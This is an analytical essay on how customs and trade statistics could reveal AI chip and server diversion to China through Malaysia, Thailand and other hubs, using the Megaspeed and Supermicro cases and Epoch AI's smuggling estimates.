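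The available export figures are too broad to show how much hardware was re-exported. Malaysia exported goods worth 198.9 billion ringgit to the United States in 2024, according to The Star's *E&E exports to US rise to RM325bil for last year* (2025). Electrical and electronic products made up 60.4% of those exports, and office machines and data-processing equipment made up 16.9% of the electrical and electronic products, which works out at about 20.3 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion).

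Malaysia imported $9.8 billion of goods that year under the codes for servers (8471.50) and computer parts (8473.30). Subtracting the $4.4 billion of American sales leaves $5.4 billion, but those sales also include printers, laptops and storage drives, so the amount left for other export markets, Malaysian data centres and ordinary offices was between $5.4 billion and $9.8 billion, before adding local output. Malaysia's recorded server exports to China were too small to change this range much. Nobody seems to have published comparable totals for Singapore, Mexico or Europe, although UN Comtrade should have them by six-digit code.

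Broader official categories cannot substitute for data on server exports. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia's trade surges amid AI boom* (2026) reports that Malaysia's exports of "AI-enabling products" rose 42.9% to 319 billion ringgit, apparently in the first four months of 2026. Over the same months, all electrical and electronic exports grew by 71 billion ringgit, or 32.1%, according to the country's trade promotion agency, MATRADE (2026), which implies a total of about 292 billion ringgit. The "AI-enabling" category is larger than all electrical and electronic exports, so it must include much besides servers.

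Malaysia's re-exports rose 35.0% from a year earlier to 38.2 billion ringgit in December 2025, while its domestic exports grew 4.0% (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2026). Forwarded servers would raise re-exports, but so would forwarded memory chips or phones. The re-export figure would also exclude most servers built in Johor, which probably count as domestic exports.

The destinations of Malaysia's exports are more suggestive. In May 2026 its monthly exports grew most to the United States, by 18.3 billion ringgit, while those to Hong Kong and mainland China grew by 6.8 billion and 4.2 billion, according to Bernama (2026). The combined increase to Hong Kong and the mainland was more than $2.5 billion in a single month, close to the $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between China's and Malaysia's server records over two years. Most of the increase is probably chips and memory at higher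 prices. Malaysia publishes a breakdown by product code that would settle this.

*The Data Center Empire in Malaysia* (2026), a newsletter post by a pseudonymous analyst, argues that most AI chips imported into Singapore continue by road to Johor. If so, Taiwan's record exports to Singapore in 2026 were partly Malaysian imports, and imports, re-exports and installed hardware should be compared for the two countries together. The evidence is mixed. Singapore's re-exports to Malaysia were growing fairly slowly in December 2025, but road shipments could have increased later or moved as goods in transit, which the re-export figures may not include.

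### Mexico, where the second leg is visible

Mexico's server imports from Taiwan would look alarming to anyone who did not also check where the servers went next. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). The 2026 imports averaged about $4.7 billion a month, well above Malaysia's record month of April 2025.

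Mexico's exports explain the surge. Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in the same six months, and the United States took 93.9% of its server exports over the year to June. At that share, about $78 billion went to American buyers, 2.7 times what Mexico had received from Taiwan. Server makers finish the machines in Mexico because their largest customers are in the United States. Servers that end up there need no US export licence.

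Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports gives −$54.5 billion, an impossible result like the one in the worked example. Mexican factories evidently build many of their servers from boards and chips that arrive under other codes, or from countries other than Taiwan. A Malaysian balance that counted only finished servers as imports could be wrong for the same reason.

Even this well-explained case leaves room for diversion. In six months, 6.1% of Mexican server exports, worth about $5 billion, went somewhere other than the United States. That is more than the whole Malaysian gap with China. There is little reason to suspect those shipments, but the totals alone can't rule out diversion.

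The main difference between Malaysia and Mexico is that little of Malaysia's onward trade in servers has been measured. If trade data at the six-digit product-code level showed Malaysia exporting several billion dollars of servers to the United States and Europe in mid-2025, its spring import surge would look much more like Mexico's. If its server exports stayed small, the hardware either remained in Malaysia or left under another product description.

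Thailand's economic planning agency has applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. Thai exports rose 12.6% in the first eleven months of 2025, yet factory output fell from a year earlier in six of those months, and factories were using only 55.49% of their capacity in November, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand set to break record China trade deficit* (2026). The agency's head, Danucha Pichayanan, suggested that some exports were "pass-through" goods that Thai factories had barely touched. His concern covered goods of all kinds, many of them from China, so it is little evidence about AI servers moving to China. Taiwanese companies also assemble servers in Thailand, so a comparison of Thai imports with re-exports and installed hardware would need to include local output.

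### From dollars to GPUs

Installed hardware is easier to think about in chips than in dollars, because data centres have limited power and each chip needs a roughly known amount. Converting customs dollars into chips requires a price per GPU, which one company's records provide.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia servers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). They work out to about $33,800 per GPU, including its share of the server's cost.

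Other records suggest a range of prices per GPU. The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals*, a Reuters report on the company's internal documents, lists an order for 2,362 H100 servers at $578 million. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about $30,600 per GPU, and the larger H200 orders come out slightly lower. Nvidia's newer GB300 chips are at the top of the range. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing 17,544 of them in November 2025 for about $787 million, or roughly $44,900 each.

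The conversion is then

GPUs = recorded value × share that is AI hardware ÷ value per GPU

In the circulated "GPU" series, Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia from January to April 2025 total $6.45 billion. If all of it was AI hardware at Megaspeed's average price, Malaysia received about 190,000 GPUs.

A figure for power per GPU is harder to find. The pseudonymous analyst estimates that Singapore and Malaysia imported $13 billion to $15 billion of Nvidia GPUs in the first four months of 2026, enough for 0.5 to 0.7 gigawatts of data centres. The midpoints of those ranges imply about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU at $34,000 each, or 1.9 kilowatts at $45,000. This is a rough estimate from a single source, but it is plausible, since Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per GPU, before cooling.

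| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the $6.45 billion that is AI hardware | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Value per GPU | $44,900 | $33,800 | $30,500 |
| GPUs | 108,000 | 191,000 | 211,000 |
| Power needed at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per GPU | 160–220 MW | 290–380 MW | 320–420 MW |

The 75% in the low case is a guess that allows for ordinary computers, spare parts and network equipment. Shipments in 2022, before the AI boom, averaged $68 million a month, which would put the ordinary share closer to 4%.

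Malaysia plausibly had enough data-centre space for the middle estimate of 190,000 GPUs. One of the leases in Megaspeed's records, a May 2025 agreement with the Malaysian operator YTL, covers 96 megawatts over seven years for $897 million, and three or four leases of that size would house them. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 had begun operating by November 2026. It is less clear that enough space was ready when the servers arrived in spring 2025, and much of the capacity holds ordinary cloud servers.

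The estimates range from 160 to 420 megawatts. If 50,000 GPUs had left for China, the data centres would need 75 to 100 megawatts less, a difference too small to detect within that 260-megawatt range. A national comparison could reveal diversion only if it involved most of the hardware. Some of the GPUs may also have left Malaysia lawfully, inside servers that local factories exported.

### Megaspeed as a balance for one company

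Applying the same calculation to a single buyer avoids the problems with product codes and prices, because the records already count GPUs. Megaspeed bought complete servers, so local output is zero. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Nvidia visited the company's data centres and catalogued hardware equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

| | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Imports, 2023 to November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
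| Exports | none known |
| Catalogued by Nvidia | about 86,000 |
| Unexplained | about 50,000 |

At $34,000 each, the 50,000 unexplained GPUs would be worth $1.7 billion. In estimating how much computing power has been smuggled to China, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of these GPUs were diverted.

The import figure looks sound because two independent sets of records agree closely, which is rare in this subject. Besides the H100 servers, Megaspeed's records list a July 2025 order for 249 GB300 "computing modules" at $804 million. If each module is a standard 72-GPU rack, the order was for 17,928 GPUs at about $44,800 each. The customs records for November show 17,544 GPUs, 98% of the order, at almost exactly that price.

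The match is also awkward for Nvidia, which says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. The seller in the July order was Aivres, a California server company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Nvidia sells most data-centre GPUs through server makers and distributors such as Aivres. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* notes that chips become much harder to trace once inside a server.

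The catalogued figure is less reliable. Nvidia told US officials that it had been to sites run by eight operators, but Stanciuc reports that two of the eight denied housing any of Megaspeed's equipment. If Nvidia's count included any GPUs at those two operators' sites, the gap is larger than 50,000.

The mix of models raises another difficulty. More than half of the imported GPUs were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), but Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwells. That leaves fewer than 68,000 imported GPUs of older models, while the catalogue would have to contain about 80,000. Either "half" refers to value rather than number, or Megaspeed had older GPUs that the customs records missed. In the second case, the extra older GPUs would partly conceal a Blackwell shortfall that could exceed 60,000. Each model should therefore have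 its own balance.

#### The innocent explanations

Nvidia's main explanation is storage. In mid-November 2025 the company said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were where they should be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, including hardware that was in separate warehouses and had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the number in the warehouses matched the number missing.

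The timing of Megaspeed's purchases makes storage plausible. Cryptopolitan reports that the company completed most of them in the six weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule's May 2025 deadline. Its 96-megawatt lease with YTL dates from that same May, and a proposed 100-megawatt site was due only in 2026, so it could easily have had tens of thousands of GPUs with nowhere to install them. Because more than half of its $4.6 billion in purchases fell within those six weeks, Megaspeed may also account for much of Malaysia's record April imports, though part of its hardware went to Indonesia.

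Late arrivals could also account for some of the gap. The 136,000 includes the 17,544 GB300s that arrived in November 2025. If Nvidia finished counting before then, the gap shrinks to about 32,500.

Megaspeed bought so much hardware to rent it to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful at the time. Its records include a $445 million agreement with Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for 2,248 computing modules. Megaspeed ordered the same number of H200 servers from Aivres, so it probably bought them to rent to Alibaba. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went through.

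The opening of new sites has not made the storage explanation easier to confirm. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres told lenders in February 2026 that it had given another tenant 68.4 megawatts once earmarked for Megaspeed. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per GPU, that capacity would have supported 34,000 to 46,000 GPUs, most of the missing number. Megaspeed may have found room elsewhere, but no public count shows where.

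#### What the authorities have found

Bloomberg's 2025 investigation found no clear evidence that the chips had gone to China. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* reports that the internal records show no such shipment either, and that the United States blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026 over the risk of diversion. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

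Singapore's police and customs have been examining since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence of an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive, though they judged that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role.

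Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census with serial numbers would provide the installed-hardware figure directly, if the firm also counted GPUs in warehouses and published the result.

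Malaysian customs is now helping to look for the missing export figure. On 13 November 2026 the trade ministry said it was working with customs to determine whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had re-exported any of its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). It added that it had never cleared Speedmatrix of wrongdoing. If a trader disguised the servers or moved them in transit, officers will have to find the hardware itself.

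### Malaysia's planned disclosure rule

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the country would require data centres by law to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. He said some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The law is meant to ensure that restricted chips are for use in Malaysia, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

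The GPU declarations would count imports in chips rather than dollars, so the conversion would no longer need price assumptions. They would not show how many chips are installed, because a company can import a GPU, declare it and then send it away. Electricity use is meant to help estimate installed hardware, but it gives only a loose check. A data centre that draws 50 megawatts could be running 25,000 to 33,000 GPUs at full load, or many more that are mostly idle.

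Johari also wants operators to pay for power they reserve but don't use. That might push companies such as Megaspeed to give up space they aren't filling, which would make leases a better guide to installed hardware.

The rule will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, and the ministry has yet to collect details of the operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Speedmatrix is a tenant in other companies' buildings, and Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out that operators who only provide space and power may know little about who uses the machines. If the duty to file falls on the operator alone, the declarations could miss GPUs that a tenant imported and never installed.

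## What the statistics showed in known diversion cases

Prosecutors, customs officers, journalists and researchers have described several diversions in enough detail to test the methods on them. Their evidence came from indictments, seizures and company records. An analyst can look up each diversion's route and month in the public trade figures and see whether anything would have stood out.

### Supermicro and the Thai route

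The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker with a factory in Johor. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three had an unnamed Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. All three have pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

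Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies the unnamed buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, citing people familiar with the matter. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON, and Bloomberg could not reach it. The same people named Alibaba as one of the final customers, but Alibaba denies this. OBON's import records match the timeline in the indictment. Its imports under the code for AI servers fell steeply when Supermicro paused shipments to the buyer in October 2024, then recovered in 2025 and rose steeply in April and May.

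Many of the servers began their journey in the United States, where Supermicro assembled them. They went to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, whose logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. If everyone had filed honest declarations, four countries would have recorded the same machine like this:

| Official figures | Where the server would appear |
|---|---|
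| US exports | To Thailand if the exporter named the final buyer, otherwise to Taiwan |
| Taiwan's exports | To Thailand as a re-export, if the server formally entered Taiwan |
| Thailand's imports | From the United States, where it was assembled |
| China's imports | Also from the United States |

A mirror comparison of Taiwan and Thailand would show a shortfall on the Thai side even though the first leg was declared honestly. It would correctly flag the diverted shipments but wrongly suggest a false declaration on that leg.

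The Chinese importers also had an unusual motive to lie about the servers' origin. China charged an extra 125% tariff on American goods from 12 April to 14 May 2025, almost exactly the weeks in question. Unless an exemption applied, an importer who declared the true origin of a $400,000 server would have owed $500,000 in extra tariffs.

#### Taiwan's exports to Thailand

Taiwan's annual export totals would not have drawn attention to Thailand, through which $2.5 billion of servers had allegedly travelled. Taiwan's exports to Thailand rose only 8.15% in 2025, to NT$401.7 billion (about $12.8 billion), Taiwan News reported. ING's *Taiwan’s trade surplus nearly doubled in 2025 amid AI-driven demand* puts the growth of Taiwan's exports at 34.9% overall and 89.6% for Malaysia. An analyst who ranked destinations by growth would have investigated Malaysia rather than Thailand.

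The increase in Taiwan's exports to Thailand, about $1 billion, is puzzlingly small. Most of the alleged $2.5 billion in purchases probably fell in 2025, since the buyer accounted for just under $100 million of Supermicro's revenue in the quarter to June 2024. If purchases rose from $0.5 billion in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025, that $1.5 billion rise would exceed the whole increase in exports. Other exports to Thailand may have shrunk, but more likely some of the servers were not counted in these exports because they passed through Taiwan in transit or came straight from the United States.

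The monthly figures are a little more suggestive. Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics April 2025* and its *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics May 2025* (2025) give these exports of all goods, in billions of dollars:

| Month | ASEAN total | Malaysia | Singapore | Rest of ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 10.46 | 4.24 | 3.07 | 3.15 |
| May 2025 | 9.83 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 4.49 |

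Exports to the rest of ASEAN, which includes Thailand, jumped by $1.3 billion in the month when OBON's imports were climbing, then dropped back to $3.5 billion by September. But the category also includes Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, and exports to any of them could have caused the jump. The Taipei Times reported record first-half exports to Vietnam and Laos as well as Thailand, and a Taiwanese report attributed the growth partly to manufacturers moving out of China.

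Thailand's imports of capital goods from Taiwan rose 61.7% in May from a year earlier, according to SCB EIC (2025), the research arm of a Thai bank. But if Thai customs recorded the American-assembled servers as imports from the United States, the increase came from other equipment.

#### Thailand's exports to China

The second leg, from Thailand to China, is even harder to see in the statistics. The Nation's *Thailand's imports from China hit record high amid trade uncertainty* reports that Thai exports to China rose 3.2% in April 2025, or about $110 million, to $3.55 billion. In May they rose 28%, according to Thailand Now's *Thai exports hit record high in May, led by tech & agriculture*. If the base was about the same as April's, that increase would be nearly $1 billion, enough to include all the allegedly diverted servers. But May is also durian season, and China is the main buyer, so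 fruit exports could also explain some of the increase.

Specialists could not have picked out the $510 million in servers from Thailand's trade totals. Forecasters expected a trade deficit of $1.2 billion in April, but it was $3.3 billion, according to Kaohoon International's *Thailand Swings to Trade Deficit as Import Surge Overshadows Export Gains*. The forecasting error was about four times the value of the servers.

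#### Two tests that the alleged scheme would have passed

OBON's imports peaked just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May 2025 and slowed over the following months, before the Bureau of Industry and Security asked in late summer for a hold on all shipments to the buyer. This pattern usually suggests stockpiling, but a trader planning to divert servers had the same reason to beat the deadline as an honest data centre. The dip in Malaysia's imports after May 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of innocent stockpiling than it seems.

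The case also casts doubt on counts of installed hardware. Prosecutors say the defendants placed thousands of non-working replica servers in the buyer's warehouses for Supermicro's auditors. They allegedly reused some for a US Commerce Department inspection, after using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels. Subtracting this supposedly installed hardware from Thailand's imports would have shown little or nothing missing.

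Some indictments describe trade that never happened, so customs statistics would correctly contain no record of it. Days after the Supermicro charges, prosecutors accused three other people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Nvidia told CRN that the three received no GPUs from the company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

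### The rack in Shanghai

Loan filings and serial numbers show where the Gigabyte rack started and where it ended up, but not how it got there. Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that it didn't know how the rack had reached China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. It also said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that Gigabyte's Malaysian customer is not among the seven Southeast Asian companies that Washington had just blacklisted.

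Taiwan's exports to Malaysia were $3.51 billion in October 2025, according to the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center, so a rack worth about $3.6 million would have added 0.1% to that month's total.

This case may involve more hardware. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million in AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former owner, had used to raise finance. Much of the equipment was listed at the same data centre. The records don't establish that it was restricted or came through Malaysia. Even if all of it had left Taiwan for Malaysia in October 2025, it would have made up less than 8% of Taiwan's exports to Malaysia that month. Those exports fell by $630 million the following month, more than twice the equipment's value.

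### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers in Kuala Lumpur airport's free trade zone on 5 June 2026. The traders had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The headline gives the value in Singapore dollars, equal to about US$13 million, or US$180,000 a server. The 30 servers seized in October were worth more than twice as much each, so the two shipments probably contained different models.

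The seizures prove that someone used false descriptions, which the other cases only suggest, but other details are less certain. Officials say both shipments were going to another Asian country without the required permit, but they have not named the country, the chips or the traders, citing a continuing investigation.

The servers would probably not have appeared in Malaysia's trade figures, because the totals normally exclude goods in transit and officers stopped both shipments before they left. The sending country may have recorded an export, but under a code for parts and possibly at a low declared value. At 130 kilograms each, the 72 servers in the June shipment would have weighed about nine tonnes, which is not unusual for a shipment of computer parts.

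Customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June, according to the Associated Press (2026). If all five were about the same size, they would total about $65 million, less than 2% of the $3.46 billion of goods that Taiwan alone sent to Malaysia in May 2026. Seizures also include only failed attempts, so they don't show how many servers got through.

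### Fifty shipments under their own names

Some exporters described restricted chips accurately. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, by searching trade records of individual shipments for chips identified by name. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, less than the price of one modern eight-GPU server.

A similar search in All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060. In two of them, a Vietnamese electronics company sent Nvidia A100 chips to a firm in Hong Kong, 8 in July 2024 and 16 in October 2024. The chips had reached Vietnam from Nvidia's Singapore branch via Taiwan.

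These records are good evidence that somebody declared a restricted chip for export to Hong Kong or China. Proving an offence would also require checking that the exporter had no licence, and nobody has reported a conviction for any of the 50 shipments. C4ADS says its total almost certainly understates the real volume, because it counts only chips named explicitly in the documents. A shipment like the one in June 2026, declared as "computer components", would not have matched its search.

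Because these exporters made truthful declarations, the official totals should include the goods under a suitable code and with the right destination, but the amounts are too small to notice. The $13.4 million total averages about $370,000 a month over three years and equals 0.2% of the $6.45 billion in "GPUs" that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025.

### How large a diversion would have to be

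The table compares each case with the most relevant monthly flow from Taiwan. The comparison for the June seizure assumes that the servers came from Taiwan, which officials have not said.

| Case | Value | Monthly flow from Taiwan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, April–May 2025 | $510 million | All goods to Thailand, 2025 average: $1.07 billion | 48% |
| Seizure, June 2026 | $13 million | All goods to Malaysia, May 2026: $3.46 billion | 0.4% |
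| Gigabyte rack, late 2025 | $3.6 million | All goods to Malaysia, October 2025: $3.51 billion | 0.1% |
| C4ADS's shipments, 2023–25 | $0.37 million a month | "GPUs" to Malaysia, January–April 2025 average: $1.61 billion | 0.02% |

Only the Supermicro case was large enough that someone might have noticed it in the statistics, and how likely that was depended on the hub. It would have been easy to miss in Malaysia. In the circulated series, Taiwanese "GPU" exports to Malaysia rose by $0.78 billion between March and April 2025, so all $510 million could have fitted inside that one month's increase.

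Ordinary variation gives a rough minimum for what a monthly series can reveal. From August 2025 to January 2026, Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia were $3.74, $3.05, $3.51, $2.88, $2.50 and $2.71 billion. Their average is $3.06 billion and their standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about $0.47 billion. If the months vary independently around a steady level, an increase stands out by the usual statistical standard when it exceeds

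2 × 0.47 × √(1/n + 1/m) billion dollars a month,

where n is the number of months before the change and m the number after it.

| Comparison | Smallest visible increase per month | Total over the later period | GPUs at $34,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month against the previous six | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 30,000 |
| Six months against the previous six | $0.54 billion | $3.3 billion | 96,000 |
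| Twelve months against the previous twelve | $0.38 billion | $4.6 billion | 136,000 |

Waiting longer makes a smaller monthly flow detectable, but by then more hardware has been diverted. These minimums are also optimistic, because a new increase is harder to detect when trade is already growing.

A narrower product code makes diversion easier to detect when trade is low and steady. In 2022, an extra $100 million would have more than doubled the average monthly value of the circulated "GPU" series. By early 2025 the series varied so much that several hundred million dollars of diverted chips could have gone unnoticed.

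Thailand is an intermediate case. If Taiwan's exports to Thailand vary by the same proportion as its exports to Malaysia, the smallest increase visible in a single month is about $360 million. The allegedly diverted $510 million would be visible if it all left Taiwan in one month, but not if it was split evenly between April and May.

### How the inquiries began

No official inquiry into diverted AI chips is publicly known to have started from aggregate trade statistics. One may have, since agencies rarely explain what first drew their attention.

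In the Supermicro case, the early warning was a rapid rise in sales to one customer in the company's own accounts, which prompted an audit and a pause in shipments in October 2024. Analysts apply the same reasoning to import surges, but the company's accounts also identified the customer. Bloomberg compared OBON's import records with the indictment only after prosecutors had brought the charges.

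Journalists learned of the Shanghai rack from Chinese financial filings, and officers found the airport servers by inspecting cargo. Malaysia's inquiry in June 2025 followed a news report that engineers had flown in from Beijing with hard drives of training data for 300 rented Nvidia servers, according to Shilov in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*. The inquiry found no evidence of illicit trade. In May 2026, Thailand's investment agency said it was working with customs to check all electronics imports and exports after unconfirmed reports that local firms were re-exporting Nvidia chips, The Nation reported.

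The trade records that matter later in an investigation are the documents for individual shipments. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking chips' locations by mobile network, investigators in this and similar cases worked from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards.

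National totals have featured more in the policy debate, for example over the curbs that US officials drafted for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025. But even in that case, Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor Nvidia shipments before the record April figure existed.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Trade statistics have also played little part in estimates of the total amount smuggled. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent in places like Malaysia.

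Epoch AI reasoned that every smuggled chip must leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so it estimated the total in two ways. It ran each calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from a list of cases in indictments and news investigations, which together involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch AI discounts these figures because some allegations may be false and some hardware may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs. It then divides the total by the share of smuggling that it thinks has been uncovered.

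A simplified version uses the middle of each range. Removing a quarter of Supermicro's total and half of Megaspeed's leaves about 191,000. Epoch AI's 80% allowance for accurate reporting reduces that to 153,000. The final step is

total = 153,000 ÷ detection rate

| Detection rate | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

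Epoch AI's central detection rate is about 25%, and its simulation gives a median total of 530,000. The main text of its report puts the 90% range for the rate at 10% to 80%, while a note puts it at 10% to 60%. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33%. The detection rate for chip smuggling could easily differ from both.

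Epoch AI's resale calculation starts with sellers of restricted chips in China, dozens of whom had spoken to journalists. It multiplies an estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a middleman. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

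The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on diversion. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that some overlap was likely. Both may also count some of the same chips, and both depend on what reporters found.

#### The earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates came out lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. In April 2025 Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure to project smuggling for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison converts the results into H100-equivalents:

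| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation, some models of which are each equivalent to several H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. Their chip counts over the two years differ less, at 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI.

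The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its seller numbers and sales volumes for 2024 largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, the error would carry through to the other two estimates.

#### How trade data could narrow the range

Both ends of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, could be tested against trade data once converted into dollars. The Supermicro servers work out at about $17,700 per H100-equivalent and Megaspeed's missing GPUs at about $15,300. At those prices, the low end would have cost $4.4 billion to $5.1 billion and the high end $24 billion to $28 billion.

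Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's server records. If all of it was smuggled AI hardware, it would amount to roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents from one hub. If similar gaps for Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam brought the total above $5 billion, and legitimate trade didn't explain them, Epoch AI's minimum estimate would look too low. A small total wouldn't show that the minimum is too high, because it could mean either that little was smuggled or that importers hid the goods on arrival.

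Hub imports could test the upper estimate of 1.6 million, because smugglers can't forward more hardware than the hubs received. An analyst would add up the suspected hubs' AI hardware imports for 2024 and 2025, then subtract lawful exports and installed machines. If much less than $24 billion remained, the estimate would be too high, unless a lot of hardware had reached China directly or entered the hubs under false descriptions. The Thai case suggests counting American exports as well as Taiwanese ones.

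The detection rate is the most valuable number to estimate more accurately. Investigators can estimate it the way ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking and releasing some fish and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose investigators have exposed 10 diverting companies, and a separate search of company-level import records leads inspectors to 12, of which 3 were already on the first list. The investigators' detection rate would be 3 ÷ 12 = 25%, which implies about 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 diverting companies in all.

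The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but both would tend to find the largest importers, so the overlap would be too big and the estimated total too low. It also counts companies rather than chips, and a few companies may account for most of the hardware. Still, it would replace a rate borrowed from tax evasion with one measured for chip smuggling, using the kind of import records that Bloomberg obtained for OBON.
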